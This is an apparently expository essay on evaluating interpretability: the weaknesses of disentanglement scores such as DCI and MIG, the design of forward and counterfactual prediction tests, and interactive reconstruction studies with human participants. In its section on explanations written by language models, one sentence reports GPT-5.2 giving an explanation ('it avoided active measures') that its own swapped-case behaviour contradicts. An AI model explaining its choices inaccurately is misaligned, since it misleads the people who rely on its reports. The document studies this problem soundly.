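1. The experimenter trains ten predictors, one for each factor. The predictor for size relies on the single dimension, which gets an importance of 1.
2. The other nine predictors have nothing to work with. Given plenty of data, a lasso sets their weights to zero. The dimension's row in the importance matrix is therefore (1, 0, 0, …, 0).
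3. A row with one nonzero entry has an entropy of 0, so the dimension's disentanglement is 1.
4. The overall score is an average over dimensions, and there is only one dimension. The result is 1.

The missing factors add only zeros to the matrix, which get no weight in the score. Informativeness does reflect the loss, because the predictors explain all the variance in one factor and none in the other nine, an average of 10%. A user of this representation could change size with a very clear slider but couldn't change anything else.

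Joshi and colleagues prove this result for unlimited data. In their own measurements with 1,000 samples, however, DCI disentanglement falls steadily as the encoder drops independent factors. The choice of predictor may explain the difference. A random forest will usually split on a useless dimension if it has no better one, and when importance means the share of splits, each missing factor then adds a full 1 to the matrix. In the example above, the row becomes (1, 1, …, 1) and disentanglement falls from 1 to 0. The same encoder can thus score 0 or 1, which is a good reason to distrust a disentanglement score published without the informativeness score and the type of predictor.

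### Correlated factors, extra dimensions and small samples

Joshi and colleagues also changed the data but kept the encoder fixed. With a perfectly disentangled encoder and at least five factors, MIG was about 0.8 when the factors were independent and about 0.2 when their correlation was 0.99. As in the example of fruit whose colour depends on its type, the low score is due to the dataset, and a person might find the representation as clear as before.

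Extra dimensions can also raise a score. For an encoder whose dimensions were all linear mixtures of the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten per factor. The larger representation was just as mixed as the smaller one, and a person would have had far more dimensions to examine.

DCI disentanglement also needed roughly 500 samples to give a stable score, and with many dimensions and few samples it came out above zero for encoders that produced only noise. Even with 20,000 samples of pure noise, Carbonneau and colleagues got more than 0.3 from the lasso version, because the lasso keeps a few accidental weights and the formula counts them as a pattern. The random forest version gave noise a score near 0.

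These encoders are artificial, and Joshi and colleagues did not test discrete factors such as shape. But the trouble with extra dimensions also occurs in real networks. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) examined networks with 1,000 dimensions, trained to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image. On the toy images, the usual scores agreed about ten-dimensional VAEs, but a 1,000-dimensional network scored well on the β-VAE score, the FactorVAE score and DCI, and poorly on MIG.

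The most telling case in that study is an untrained 1,000-dimensional network with random weights. Its FactorVAE score on dSprites was 61.4 out of 100, close to the scores of many trained ten-dimensional VAEs. With so many dimensions, some will vary less than the rest when one factor stays fixed, and the classifier can learn which ones. People probably couldn't make sense of the network's dimensions by looking at them.

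### Whether any score is good enough

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) sets two requirements for a disentanglement score. It should be high for every representation that has the property it measures, and low for every representation that lacks it. By the paper's analysis, the β-VAE score, the FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement fail both requirements.

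One of their counterexamples for DCI has two factors and two dimensions. The first dimension encodes only the first factor, with an importance of 1. The second dimension is nearly useless, with importances of 0.09 for the second factor and 0.01 for the first. DCI disentanglement is still 0.957, because the second dimension has only about a tenth of the total weight. The example is a milder form of the missing-factor problem.

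Sepliarskaia and colleagues' example of a score that is too low is less convincing. Their representation has eleven dimensions, each with 80% of its importance on its own factor and 2% on each of the other ten, and its DCI disentanglement is 0.6. They think it deserves a high score. But a slider for a dimension with a fifth of its importance on other factors could well confuse people, so 0.6 doesn't seem unreasonable.

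In their analysis, MIG meets both requirements only as a measure of completeness and only if the mutual information is exact. Carbonneau and colleagues found that, with the usual binned estimate, noise or a strongly curved relation between factor and dimension lowers MIG even when the encoder keeps the factors perfectly separate.

Carbonneau and colleagues judge DCI more favourably, calling the version with a carefully tuned random forest the best all-round choice. It handles curved relations, needs no bins, and gives no weight to dimensions that encode something the dataset's labels leave out. (MIG-sup, in the form they tested, does give weight to such dimensions, so its score drops when the labels cover only some of the factors.) They have little trust in the β-VAE score, which was still perfect for an encoder whose dimensions were each an equal mixture of two factors.

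They also recommend reporting disentanglement, completeness and informativeness separately. A higher β may separate the factors better while losing information about them, and a single combined score can't distinguish these effects. Reporting the scores separately addresses much of the criticism of DCI. In the 0.957 example, the barely encoded factor should show up as poor informativeness, provided the paper reports informativeness for each factor.

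Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, scored ten constructed encoders, including several that fail their formal definition of keeping factors apart. Three of the failures got perfect marks on the β-VAE score, MIG and DCI disentanglement, so agreement between scores doesn't guarantee that an encoder meets the definition. The definition fixes in advance which part of the representation belongs to which factor, which is stricter than most people would ask of a set of sliders. Their rotated encoder is a plainer failure, and it got 0.96 on the β-VAE score but 0.40 on DCI disentanglement and 0.17 on MIG.

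Sepliarskaia and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels, which found that the common scores were inconsistent with qualitative inspection of the learned representations. Inspection by eye is a weak standard because the inspectors already know which factors to look for. Still, if a representation looks muddled to them, a high score is little reason to expect newcomers to find it clear.

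### A checklist for a published score

1. Find out which property the score measures. A low MIG may only mean that some factors occupy several clean dimensions, and a high DCI disentanglement may hide missing factors.
2. Look for informativeness, and for a separate result for each factor, since an average can hide one that the representation ignores.
3. Ask what a random encoder would get with the same number of dimensions and samples. Joshi and colleagues advise reporting this baseline every time. If it is missing, a middling score is very hard to interpret.
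4. Compare only networks with the same number of dimensions.
5. Check the data. The factors should be independent, and there should be enough labelled examples. When Locatello and colleagues computed the scores twice, the rankings were fairly stable with 10,000 examples and much less so with 100.
6. Count the training runs. Ignore a difference between methods that is smaller than the spread between random seeds.
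7. See whether a score of a different kind, or the same formula with a different matrix, gives the same ranking.
8. Read the list of factors and ask whether the intended users think in those terms.

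## Designing a forward or counterfactual prediction test

Researchers can test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict what it will do, either on a given input (forward simulation) or after a change to an input (counterfactual simulation). Both tests are easy to run badly, because people often predict correctly for reasons unrelated to the explanation being tested. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed versions of both tests that rule out several of these reasons, and their controls are still a good place to start.

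### The procedure

Suppose a shape classifier makes mistakes on small shapes. A researcher has a method that lists, for each picture, what counted for and against the classifier's label. The researcher wants to know whether these lists help people predict the mistakes.

1. Choose the behaviour to predict. A choice between two labels, such as "square" and "ellipse", works well because the researcher knows that guessing scores 50%. Participants also shouldn't be able to get by on general knowledge.
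2. Measure accuracy without the explanation. Participants study some pictures with the classifier's labels, put them away, and predict its labels for new pictures.
3. Teach with the explanation. Participants return to the pictures they studied, which now come with the lists.
4. Test on cases outside the teaching set. Participants predict the labels from step 2 again, still without having seen explanations for those pictures.
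5. Compare. The result is the change in accuracy between the two rounds.

Hase and Bansal's forward test follows this order, with 16 texts or records to study and 16 or 32 test questions. Their counterfactual test has no separate study phase. Participants see an input, its true label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predict the model's output for the edited version. They then answer the same questions again with an explanation of the original output.

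When the same people take part in both rounds, a strong participant can't make one condition look better than the other, but participants can also improve through practice. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, though by the second round participants have also studied the examples twice and seen the questions before. A group that repeats the test without explanations would show how much scores improve from practice alone.

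In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used separate groups instead. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would label random-looking curves. A peak at one spot meant class A and a valley meant class B, and a heat map marked the spot with varying accuracy. Participants had no useful intuitions about such curves, so they had to rely on the heat map. Each person did 20 practice questions with feedback and 20 test questions without it. The researchers also registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting data, which kept them from choosing a favourable comparison afterwards.

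### Four controls and the false results they prevent

**Cases used for teaching must stay out of the test.** Many explanations contain the answer. LIME, a method that approximates a classifier near one input with a simple weighted sum, displays the predicted probability, and anyone who reads "90% positive" can predict "positive". People would then score almost perfectly even if the explanation had taught them nothing. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies in which people saw explanations of the test items. An explanation can accompany a test case if it doesn't reveal the output. Baer and colleagues' heat maps met this condition because they showed where to look on the curve but not whether it had a peak or a valley there.

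**The test needs a baseline measured without explanations.** People can learn a good deal from examples alone. Hase and Bansal's participants averaged 62.7% on text and 70.7% on tabular data before they saw any explanations. One explanation method then changed accuracy on tabular data by only 0.3 points. If the study had reported only the accuracy after explanations, about 71% would have looked like a success compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

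**The test should include equal numbers of cases the model gets right and wrong.** Hase and Bansal's classifiers were right 81% and 83% of the time, so a person who always knew the true label could predict most of their outputs without knowing anything about the classifiers. In a balanced test, that person would score 50%. Hase and Bansal also balanced the two labels, and in the counterfactual test they made half of the edits change the output, so always answering "no change" would score 50% too. By contrast, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used 20 texts from each of two datasets on which the models were 80 to 90% accurate, so a participant could do well just by classifying the texts correctly.

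A balanced test still needs the baseline, because a predictor may share the model's mistakes. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a task description and the class names. On several balanced datasets, the language models predicted the classifier's output more than 70% of the time, so they must have matched at least 40% of its errors. A sarcastic review that fools a classifier may also fool people. A balanced test also contains a far higher proportion of errors than the model normally makes, so its accuracy figures don't measure how often people would predict the model correctly in ordinary use.

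**Participants must answer every question.** Anchor, another method in the study, produces rules of the form "if these words are present, the output will almost certainly stay the same". Suppose a rule applies to one review in ten, and people who use it predict the output correctly for 95% of those reviews. The method scores 95% if they may skip the other reviews, but about 55% if they have to guess, which better reflects how much of the model's behaviour they can predict.

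Forced guesses add noise, so Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, collected a confidence rating with each answer and told participants who had no idea to guess and choose the lowest rating.

### What Hase and Bansal found

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took part again with a different dataset and method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One classifier labelled sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. The other used tabular records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

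Besides LIME and Anchor, the study included three other methods. The *prototype* method is a classifier that gives an input the class of the most similar stored example and shows people that example. The *decision boundary* method shows a series of small edits to an input that eventually change the output. The *composite* method combines the other four.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, ± the half-width of the 95% confidence interval. The first two results columns split the answers by type of data, and the last two split the same answers by type of test.

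| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

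Only LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) produced statistically significant improvements at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, we would expect one false positive on average even if no method worked, and neither result would survive a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

Prototypes helped in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may be useful only when people see them next to the input. Memory could also have contributed, since participants in the forward test couldn't look back at the explained examples, and some said they found it hard to retain what they had learned. A researcher who doesn't want to test memory could leave those examples on the screen.

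The counterfactual test had a different weakness. The program that edited the reviews swapped words for similar ones and produced sentences such as "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Predicting the classifier's output for such a sentence may have little to do with understanding how the classifier handles real reviews.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings didn't predict who would answer correctly. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for tabular data was almost the same. The composite explanations were among the best rated in both domains but didn't clearly help in either. Baer and colleagues found that ratings were associated with accuracy only in the group whose explanations were fully correct. In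 practice, people can't tell whether the explanations they see are fully correct, so a satisfaction survey is a poor replacement for the prediction test.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose people predict 65% of outputs correctly without an explanation, and a researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 75%. The usual targets are a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none, and 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For two separate groups whose answers are all independent, the number of answers needed in each group is roughly

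$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With $p_1 = 0.65$ and $p_2 = 0.75$,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2275+0.1875)}{0.01} \approx 325.$$

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number. Detecting a rise from 65% to 70% takes about 1,370 answers in each group.

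Answers from the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives $m$ answers, the required number grows by a factor of about

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (all equally right or wrong). With 20 answers each and $\rho = 0.05$, the factor is 1.95, so the test needs about 635 answers from 32 people per group.

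The real factor can be much larger. In Baer and colleagues' group with fully correct explanations, average accuracy was 69%, and individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 23.7 points. If answers had been independent, the standard deviation would have been about 10 points. This implies a $\rho$ of about 0.22 and a factor of about 5, which would raise the requirement to about 85 people per group. The spread was large because the explanations helped some participants a lot while others stayed near chance. In the group whose heat maps were only 70% correct, hardly anyone did well and the factor was about 1.4. A pilot study with poor explanations can therefore underestimate how many people the main study needs.

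Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, which would give a one-sided test 80% power to detect a difference of 8.6 points if the standard deviation were 17.3 points. Accuracy in the best group varied more than they had assumed, and the comparison between fully correct and 85% correct explanations was inconclusive. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 14.8 to a rise of 1.7.

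Testing the same people before and after they see an explanation reduces the number of answers needed. If 20% of answers change from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 10 points. About 235 questions, each answered twice, would be enough to detect that gain, as long as the pairs of answers are independent of each other.

Hase and Bansal had about 180 to 320 such before-and-after answers per method in each column of the table. But the 39 tests were spread over ten combinations of dataset and method, so each combination had only about four people, too few to detect a 10-point effect reliably. The intervals, which allow for differences between people and between questions, extend 8 to 13 points either way. Anchor's result on tabular data, for example, is compatible with anything from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 13.6. For most of the methods, the study therefore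 leaves open whether they help, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge.

### Explanations written by language models

Researchers use counterfactual tests to find out whether language models' explanations of their own answers help people predict what the models will answer to other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

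In one experiment, people read explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for their answers to yes-or-no questions, then predicted the models' answers to related questions. They were right about 80% of the time. (On a second task, GPT-4 made the predictions.) But no group made predictions without seeing the explanations, and the 80% excludes the roughly 41% of questions that people marked as impossible to predict. If people had guessed on those and been right half the time, overall accuracy would have been about 67%. The accuracy of people's predictions was almost unrelated to how plausible other people found the explanations.

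Hong and Roth's January 2026 study used both a baseline and forced answers. In the study, 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700. Hong and Roth call this an improvement, but with so few people it could easily be chance. The explanations did make the volunteers much more confident in their predictions, raising their mean rating from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

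Language models that took the same kind of test appeared to gain far more from explanations, about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. But the models could decline to answer, and the researchers counted each refusal as an error. In one typical setting, the weaker model answered 44% of questions without explanations and 77% with them, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only from 81% to 85%. Scoring each refusal as a coin flip would reduce the gain in that setting from 30 points to 14, and requiring an answer to every question would keep refusals from affecting the score.

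In most of the other 2026 work, only language models do the predicting. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five language models predict the answers of 18 models, some of which were also among the predictors, on 7,000 pairs of questions. They avoided unnatural edits by pairing real records that differed in at most two properties, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. To compare models with different baselines, the researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement:

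$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

A rise from 80% to 84% therefore counts as 20%, and the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. These averages don't show that 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it avoided active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it had the car swerve into the men.

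The benefit also seems to depend on the task and the form of the explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models to predict how a model would respond to altered inputs, with and without its explanation. Ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions, perhaps because the tasks differed from those of Mayne and colleagues. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations made specific claims that were often wrong.

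In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (June 2026) had GPT-5-mini predict models' answers to reading questions. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while seeing the most influential word barely helped. But reasoning from Llama, one of the models tested, raised accuracy by 24 points on Llama's own answers and by 18 points on other models' answers. Most of the benefit probably came from help with the passage, so the 24-point gain is a poor measure of how well the predictor understood Llama in particular.

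Poché and colleagues found another way for an explanation to score well without describing the model. They replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" so that the language models making the predictions couldn't just solve the task themselves. A sham explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for then beat every real method they compared it with. The same kind of sham explanation is worth including in a test with people. If a real explanation can't beat the sham, its score is no evidence that it conveys how the model works.

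### What carries over to representations

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of classifiers, but didn't test whether people could interpret the dimensions of a latent space. The prototype method finds its examples by distance in the model's latent space, and the decision boundary method uses that distance to choose between equally small edits, but participants saw only the resulting texts and records. The gain of 9.53 points therefore suggests at most that nearness in a latent space can be used to pick out helpful examples.

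But the design carries over well. Suppose an encoder turns each shape picture into ten numbers and a classifier labels the picture from those numbers. Participants first predict the classifier's labels from pictures alone, then study examples that show the ten numbers, and finally predict labels for the test pictures with the numbers shown. The test pictures should not appear among the examples, the classifier should be wrong on half of them, and participants should answer every question. In a counterfactual version, the researcher changes one of the ten numbers and asks whether the label will change. The correct answer should be "yes" half the time.

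Comparing two encoders with a prediction test takes more care because each encoder would normally feed its own classifier, and one classifier may be easier to predict than the other. A fair comparison tests a separate group of people on each encoder and compares each group's gain over the baseline for its classifier.

People could also pass such a test without knowing what the numbers mean. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, raise this problem with their own questionnaire about a small network that detects students gaming a tutoring system. Participants see a grid whose rows have names like "v07" and check whether it contains one of the patterns the network has learned. They can do this perfectly without knowing what v07 is or what the network is for. With the shape pictures, someone might learn that the classifier outputs "square" whenever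 the third number is low without noticing that the third number represents size.

Asking participants to describe the rule in their own words helps detect this. When Baer and colleagues did so, only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct explanations mentioned the local peaks or valleys, and some accurate predictors described the wrong pattern. Two people coded the answers independently and agreed on 86.5% of them before discussion, so the question is practical to score. However, it will miss participants who have grasped a rule but can't put it into words.

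## Testing whether people can use a whole representation

A prediction test needs a model whose answers people can predict. If a representation has a decoder, researchers can test it more directly by letting people change its numbers and watch the picture change. Kim and Mnih objected that having people judge such changes by eye is "too time-consuming and subjective". Ross and colleagues made the test less subjective with interactive reconstruction, in which people change the numbers to try to match a target picture and either succeed or fail. They also computed DCI disentanglement and MIG for some of the same models and compared these scores directly with human performance. No later study seems to have repeated that comparison.

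### How interactive reconstruction works

Suppose a decoder $g$ draws a shape from five numbers.

1. The program picks two representations at random, $z$ and $z'$, and decodes both. The picture $x = g(z)$ is the starting point and $x' = g(z')$ is the target.
2. The participant sees both pictures and a control for each dimension. A continuous dimension gets a slider, and a dimension with a few fixed values gets unlabelled radio buttons.
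3. When the participant moves a control, the decoder redraws the picture at once. The screen also shows, as a percentage, how well the picture agrees with the target.
4. The question ends when the distance $d(x, x')$ falls to a threshold $\epsilon$.
5. A participant who has tried for $T$ seconds may skip to the next question. The clock stops after three seconds without activity.

The target is always something the model can draw, so an exact match always exists. For the shape pictures, the distance is

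$$d(x,x') = \frac{\sum_i |x_i - x'_i|}{\sum_i \left(|x_i| + |x'_i|\right)},$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels. It is 0 for identical pictures and 1 for shapes that don't overlap at all. Ross and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and displayed it as 90% agreement. A square 20 pixels wide would just pass if it were two pixels too far to the left and otherwise perfect.

The time limit $T$ was 30 seconds, but many people took longer. With the hardest shape model, people spent an average of 81 seconds on each target. The researchers chose the threshold and the time limit after small pilot studies. They wanted a threshold at which people felt the pictures were close enough and a limit of about twice the usual time.

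The program records which control a participant moves, in which direction, and how much error remains. The main result is the *completion rate*, the proportion of targets that people match. The records also give the time taken, the total distance the sliders moved, and the error added up over the whole attempt. After finishing with a model, participants rate its difficulty from 1 to 7.

### Models chosen to differ

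The first two datasets have known factors. One is dSprites. The other, Sinelines, contains curves of 64 points, each the sum of a straight line and a wave:

$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5).$$

The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

Ross and colleagues compared three models on each dataset, all with five dimensions: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and what they called the ground-truth model, which used the true factors as its representation. The ground-truth model was the formula above for Sinelines, and a decoder trained to draw each picture from its recorded factors for dSprites. A good test should at least separate the ground-truth model from the autoencoder, which served as their entangled case.

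The main experiment had 90 online participants, 15 for each combination of dataset and task. The three tasks were interactive reconstruction and two versions of a rival task described below. Each participant worked with all three models in random order. In interactive reconstruction, they had five targets per model, so each completion rate comes from 75 attempts. Participants earned $6 for a session of about 18 minutes, so the cost of comparing three models is not prohibitive.

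### Scores and performance side by side

| Dataset | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Completion rate | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True generator | 1 | 1 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
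| Sinelines | True generator | 1 | 1 | 83% | 4.0 |

On both datasets, people matched more targets with the higher-scoring models. On dSprites, they matched five times as many with the true generator as with the autoencoder. This is evidence that more disentangled representations, as measured by DCI and MIG, can be easier for people to use.

Comparing these three models can't show whether DCI or MIG is the better guide, because both scores rank them in the same order. The autoencoder and the true generator were also chosen as extremes, so the main open question was where the VAE would rank. Finding out which score is better would require models that DCI and MIG rank differently, such as the FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-I that Locatello and colleagues trained on Shapes3D.

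In these results, the size of a difference in score is a poor guide to how much people benefit. On dSprites, going from the autoencoder to the VAE raises MIG by only 0.06 and the completion rate by 36 points, while going from the VAE to the true generator raises MIG by 0.91 and the completion rate by 24 points. DCI has the same problem in a milder form, and so do both scores on Sinelines. People matched about half of the VAE's targets, even though its MIG of 0.09 could suggest that it is too entangled to use.

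The two VAEs also have the same DCI score, 0.40, but people found the one for dSprites much harder (6.2 against 4.1). The datasets don't seem to explain this, since people gave the true generators nearly equal ratings. Comments from a pilot study, in which three people thought aloud as they worked, suggest a reason. On Sinelines, one participant quickly found separate controls for slope and height, and had trouble only with the wave. On dSprites, another participant found that two controls moved the shape diagonally, along paths that weren't straight, and resorted to trying things at random. Because the DCI score is an average, it doesn't show which factors are mixed together or how confusing the mixture is.

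The estimates are also imprecise. With 15 people, the 95% interval around the dSprites VAE's 51% is roughly 33% to 69%. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests across the study, so they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00011. For completion rates, only the difference between the autoencoder and the true generator is significant at that threshold, with $p = 6 \times 10^{-7}$ on dSprites and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ on Sinelines. Comparisons involving a VAE have p-values between 0.0009 and 0.006.

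That correction is conservative, since many of the 435 tests cover closely related measures. All four VAE comparisons go in the expected direction, so the VAE probably belongs in the middle. But the study firmly establishes only that people do better with a perfectly disentangled model than with a heavily entangled one. Most published comparisons are between models that differ much less in disentanglement.

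### Why guessing one dimension failed

Ross and colleagues built the rival task to resemble earlier tests of classifiers. A participant sees a picture and says whether one hidden dimension is low, medium or high. Static pictures elsewhere on the screen show what the dimension does. One version shows *exemplars*, eight examples each of low, medium and high values. The other shows latent traversals in rows of seven pictures. Participants answer two questions about each dimension and learn the right answer after each one. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

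This test failed to separate the models, although it seems a fair way to check whether people understand a dimension. With exemplars on dSprites, people answered correctly 61% of the time for the autoencoder, 76% for the VAE and 75% for the true generator. With traversals, the true generator's lead over the autoencoder was only 4 points. With exemplars on Sinelines, people did better on the autoencoder (81%) than on the true generator (65%), the opposite of the expected order. None of the differences passed the corrected threshold, but the reversal on Sinelines had a p-value of 0.003 and is hard to dismiss as noise.

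Participants' comments help explain the reversal. One first formed hypotheses about what the dimensions meant, then found them "irrelevant" to the decision. Another matched the picture to the group it most resembled. This was easy with the autoencoder on Sinelines because its low examples looked much alike, as did its high ones, so people could pick the right group without knowing what the dimension controlled.

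With the true generator, people did little better than guessing about phase and about rotation on dSprites, although they were nearly always right about shape, size and slope. Phase runs from 0 to $2\pi$, and a wave looks the same at both ends. "Low" meant the 1st to 5th percentile and "high" the 95th to 99th, so low and high examples differed by only 2 to 10% of a cycle. Rotation has the same symmetry. Some of the other factors hid each other, as when a wave has too little amplitude for anyone to see its frequency.

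Interactive reconstruction avoids the symmetry problem because participants match the picture rather than name the number. Someone who moves the phase slider to the "wrong" end still gets the right curve.

The layout of the pictures also affected how well people did. They struggled to see changes in horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures, but were almost perfect on vertical position. A low score on a task like this may reflect the display more than the representation, so researchers should try the questions on a model whose dimensions have known meanings before using them to compare models whose dimensions don't.

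### Handwritten digits

The third dataset was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It has labels for the digits but no record of factors such as slant or thickness, so Ross and colleagues could not compute DCI or MIG. They tested five kinds of model, including three from research on disentanglement:

- **InfoGAN** trains a generator to fool a second network that looks for fake images, and also rewards it for making some of its input numbers recoverable from the image.
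- The **β-TCVAE** is a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between dimensions.
- The **semi-supervised β-TCVAE** also receives each digit's label during training. Users get a separate control that selects the digit.

This time, each of the 105 participants worked with only one model and had seven targets. The required agreement was 75%, and people could skip after 45 seconds.

| Model | Continuous dimensions | Completion rate | Difficulty (1–7) |
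|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% | 5.0 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5 | 73% | 3.4 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10 | 71% | 4.4 |

The table only partly supports Ross and colleagues' conclusion that methods which improve disentanglement on synthetic data also improve interpretability on real data. The VAE was clearly easier to use than the autoencoder on both synthetic datasets but hardly differed from it on the real data. The β-TCVAE did 24 points better than the autoencoder on the real data, but there were only 15 people per model, and the published means and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.01.

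The semi-supervised model did best, and its lead over the five-dimensional autoencoder is the most convincing. The difference in completion rates has a p-value of 0.0006, which misses the corrected significance threshold, but the difference in accumulated error meets it. However, the semi-supervised model was trained with human labels. In a separate think-aloud study with ten students, all mentioned being able to choose the digit. The result shows the value of giving people a control they already understand, but it is weaker evidence about methods that have to find the factors without labels.

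The measure of agreement must also be chosen carefully for real images. Eight of the ten students said the percentage didn't match how similar the images looked to them. If the displayed number falls while a picture is visibly improving, a participant may abandon a correct idea about what a slider does.

Ross and colleagues excluded participants who matched none of the seven digit targets, so they needed 156 people to get 105. They kept 88% of those who worked with the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model but only 42% of those who worked with the ten-dimensional autoencoder. The results therefore leave out many more people who failed completely with the autoencoder than with the semi-supervised model.

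Excluding these people makes the autoencoder look better than it was. If they had all matched nothing, the autoencoder's completion rate would fall from 35% to about 15% and the semi-supervised model's from 71% to about 62%, widening the gap from 36 points to 47. But not all the exclusions were due to the representation. Several people never noticed that they could use the radio buttons, which only InfoGAN and the semi-supervised model had. A practice question with radio buttons would have prevented that problem, and reporting results for everyone who started would have let readers judge the effect of dropout.

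### Matching a target by trial and error

Several students described working without understanding the controls. They moved one slider until the agreement stopped rising, then went on to the next. One found this less demanding than trying to understand a complicated model, and thought it would be possible to hold a conversation while doing it. Perhaps everyone worked this way on every model and happened to reach the target more easily on some.

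Ross and colleagues consider whether this could happen because a model that can produce only a narrow range of pictures leaves people less to search through. The β-TCVAE made the least accurate copies of the digits, which suggests a narrow range, and this may have helped people match its targets. But range can't be the whole explanation. People did better with the semi-supervised model, even though it made more accurate copies than the β-TCVAE. On Sinelines, the true generator could produce every curve in the dataset exactly, and it had the highest completion rate of all.

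Blind search also works better on disentangled models, an advantage this reply leaves out. Suppose the target lies four steps straight above the shape.

- **Separate controls.** One slider moves the shape sideways and the other moves it up and down. Someone who sets each slider in turn to bring the shape as close as possible to the target finishes in one pass.
- **Mixed controls.** The first slider moves the shape sideways, and the second moves it right and up by equal amounts. The first slider can't help at the start. The second gets closest at two steps right and two up. On the next pass, the first slider brings the shape back under the target and the second takes it to one step right and three up. Each further pass halves the remaining error.

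The person in this example understands nothing in either case but is much faster with the separate controls. Some of the difference in completion rates could therefore arise because separate controls are faster to search, even without understanding them. This would give an advantage to the same models that score well on DCI and MIG.

The better evidence for understanding is what participants said and how they changed. With the true generator for dSprites, one person named what all five controls did while working on the first target. With the semi-supervised digit model, people said they knew which control to use and which way to move it. They could also type in a name for each control, and all five students who used the five-dimensional version gave one of its controls a name related to rotation or skew. No dimension of the five-dimensional autoencoder got more than one name. Blind search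 doesn't explain why people working separately chose similar names.

Online participants also improved most consistently between their first and last few targets when they used the true generators or the semi-supervised models. With the autoencoders, they sometimes got worse, perhaps because they gave up. Together, these results make it likely that people understood the disentangled models better, but it is unclear how much of the 60-point gap on dSprites is due to understanding.

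The researcher could improve the task by hiding the picture until the participant has set the sliders, which would make it a prediction test. The researcher could also have a simple program attempt every target by adjusting one slider at a time. If the gap in completion rates between models is the same for the program as for people, people's completion rates are weak evidence of understanding.

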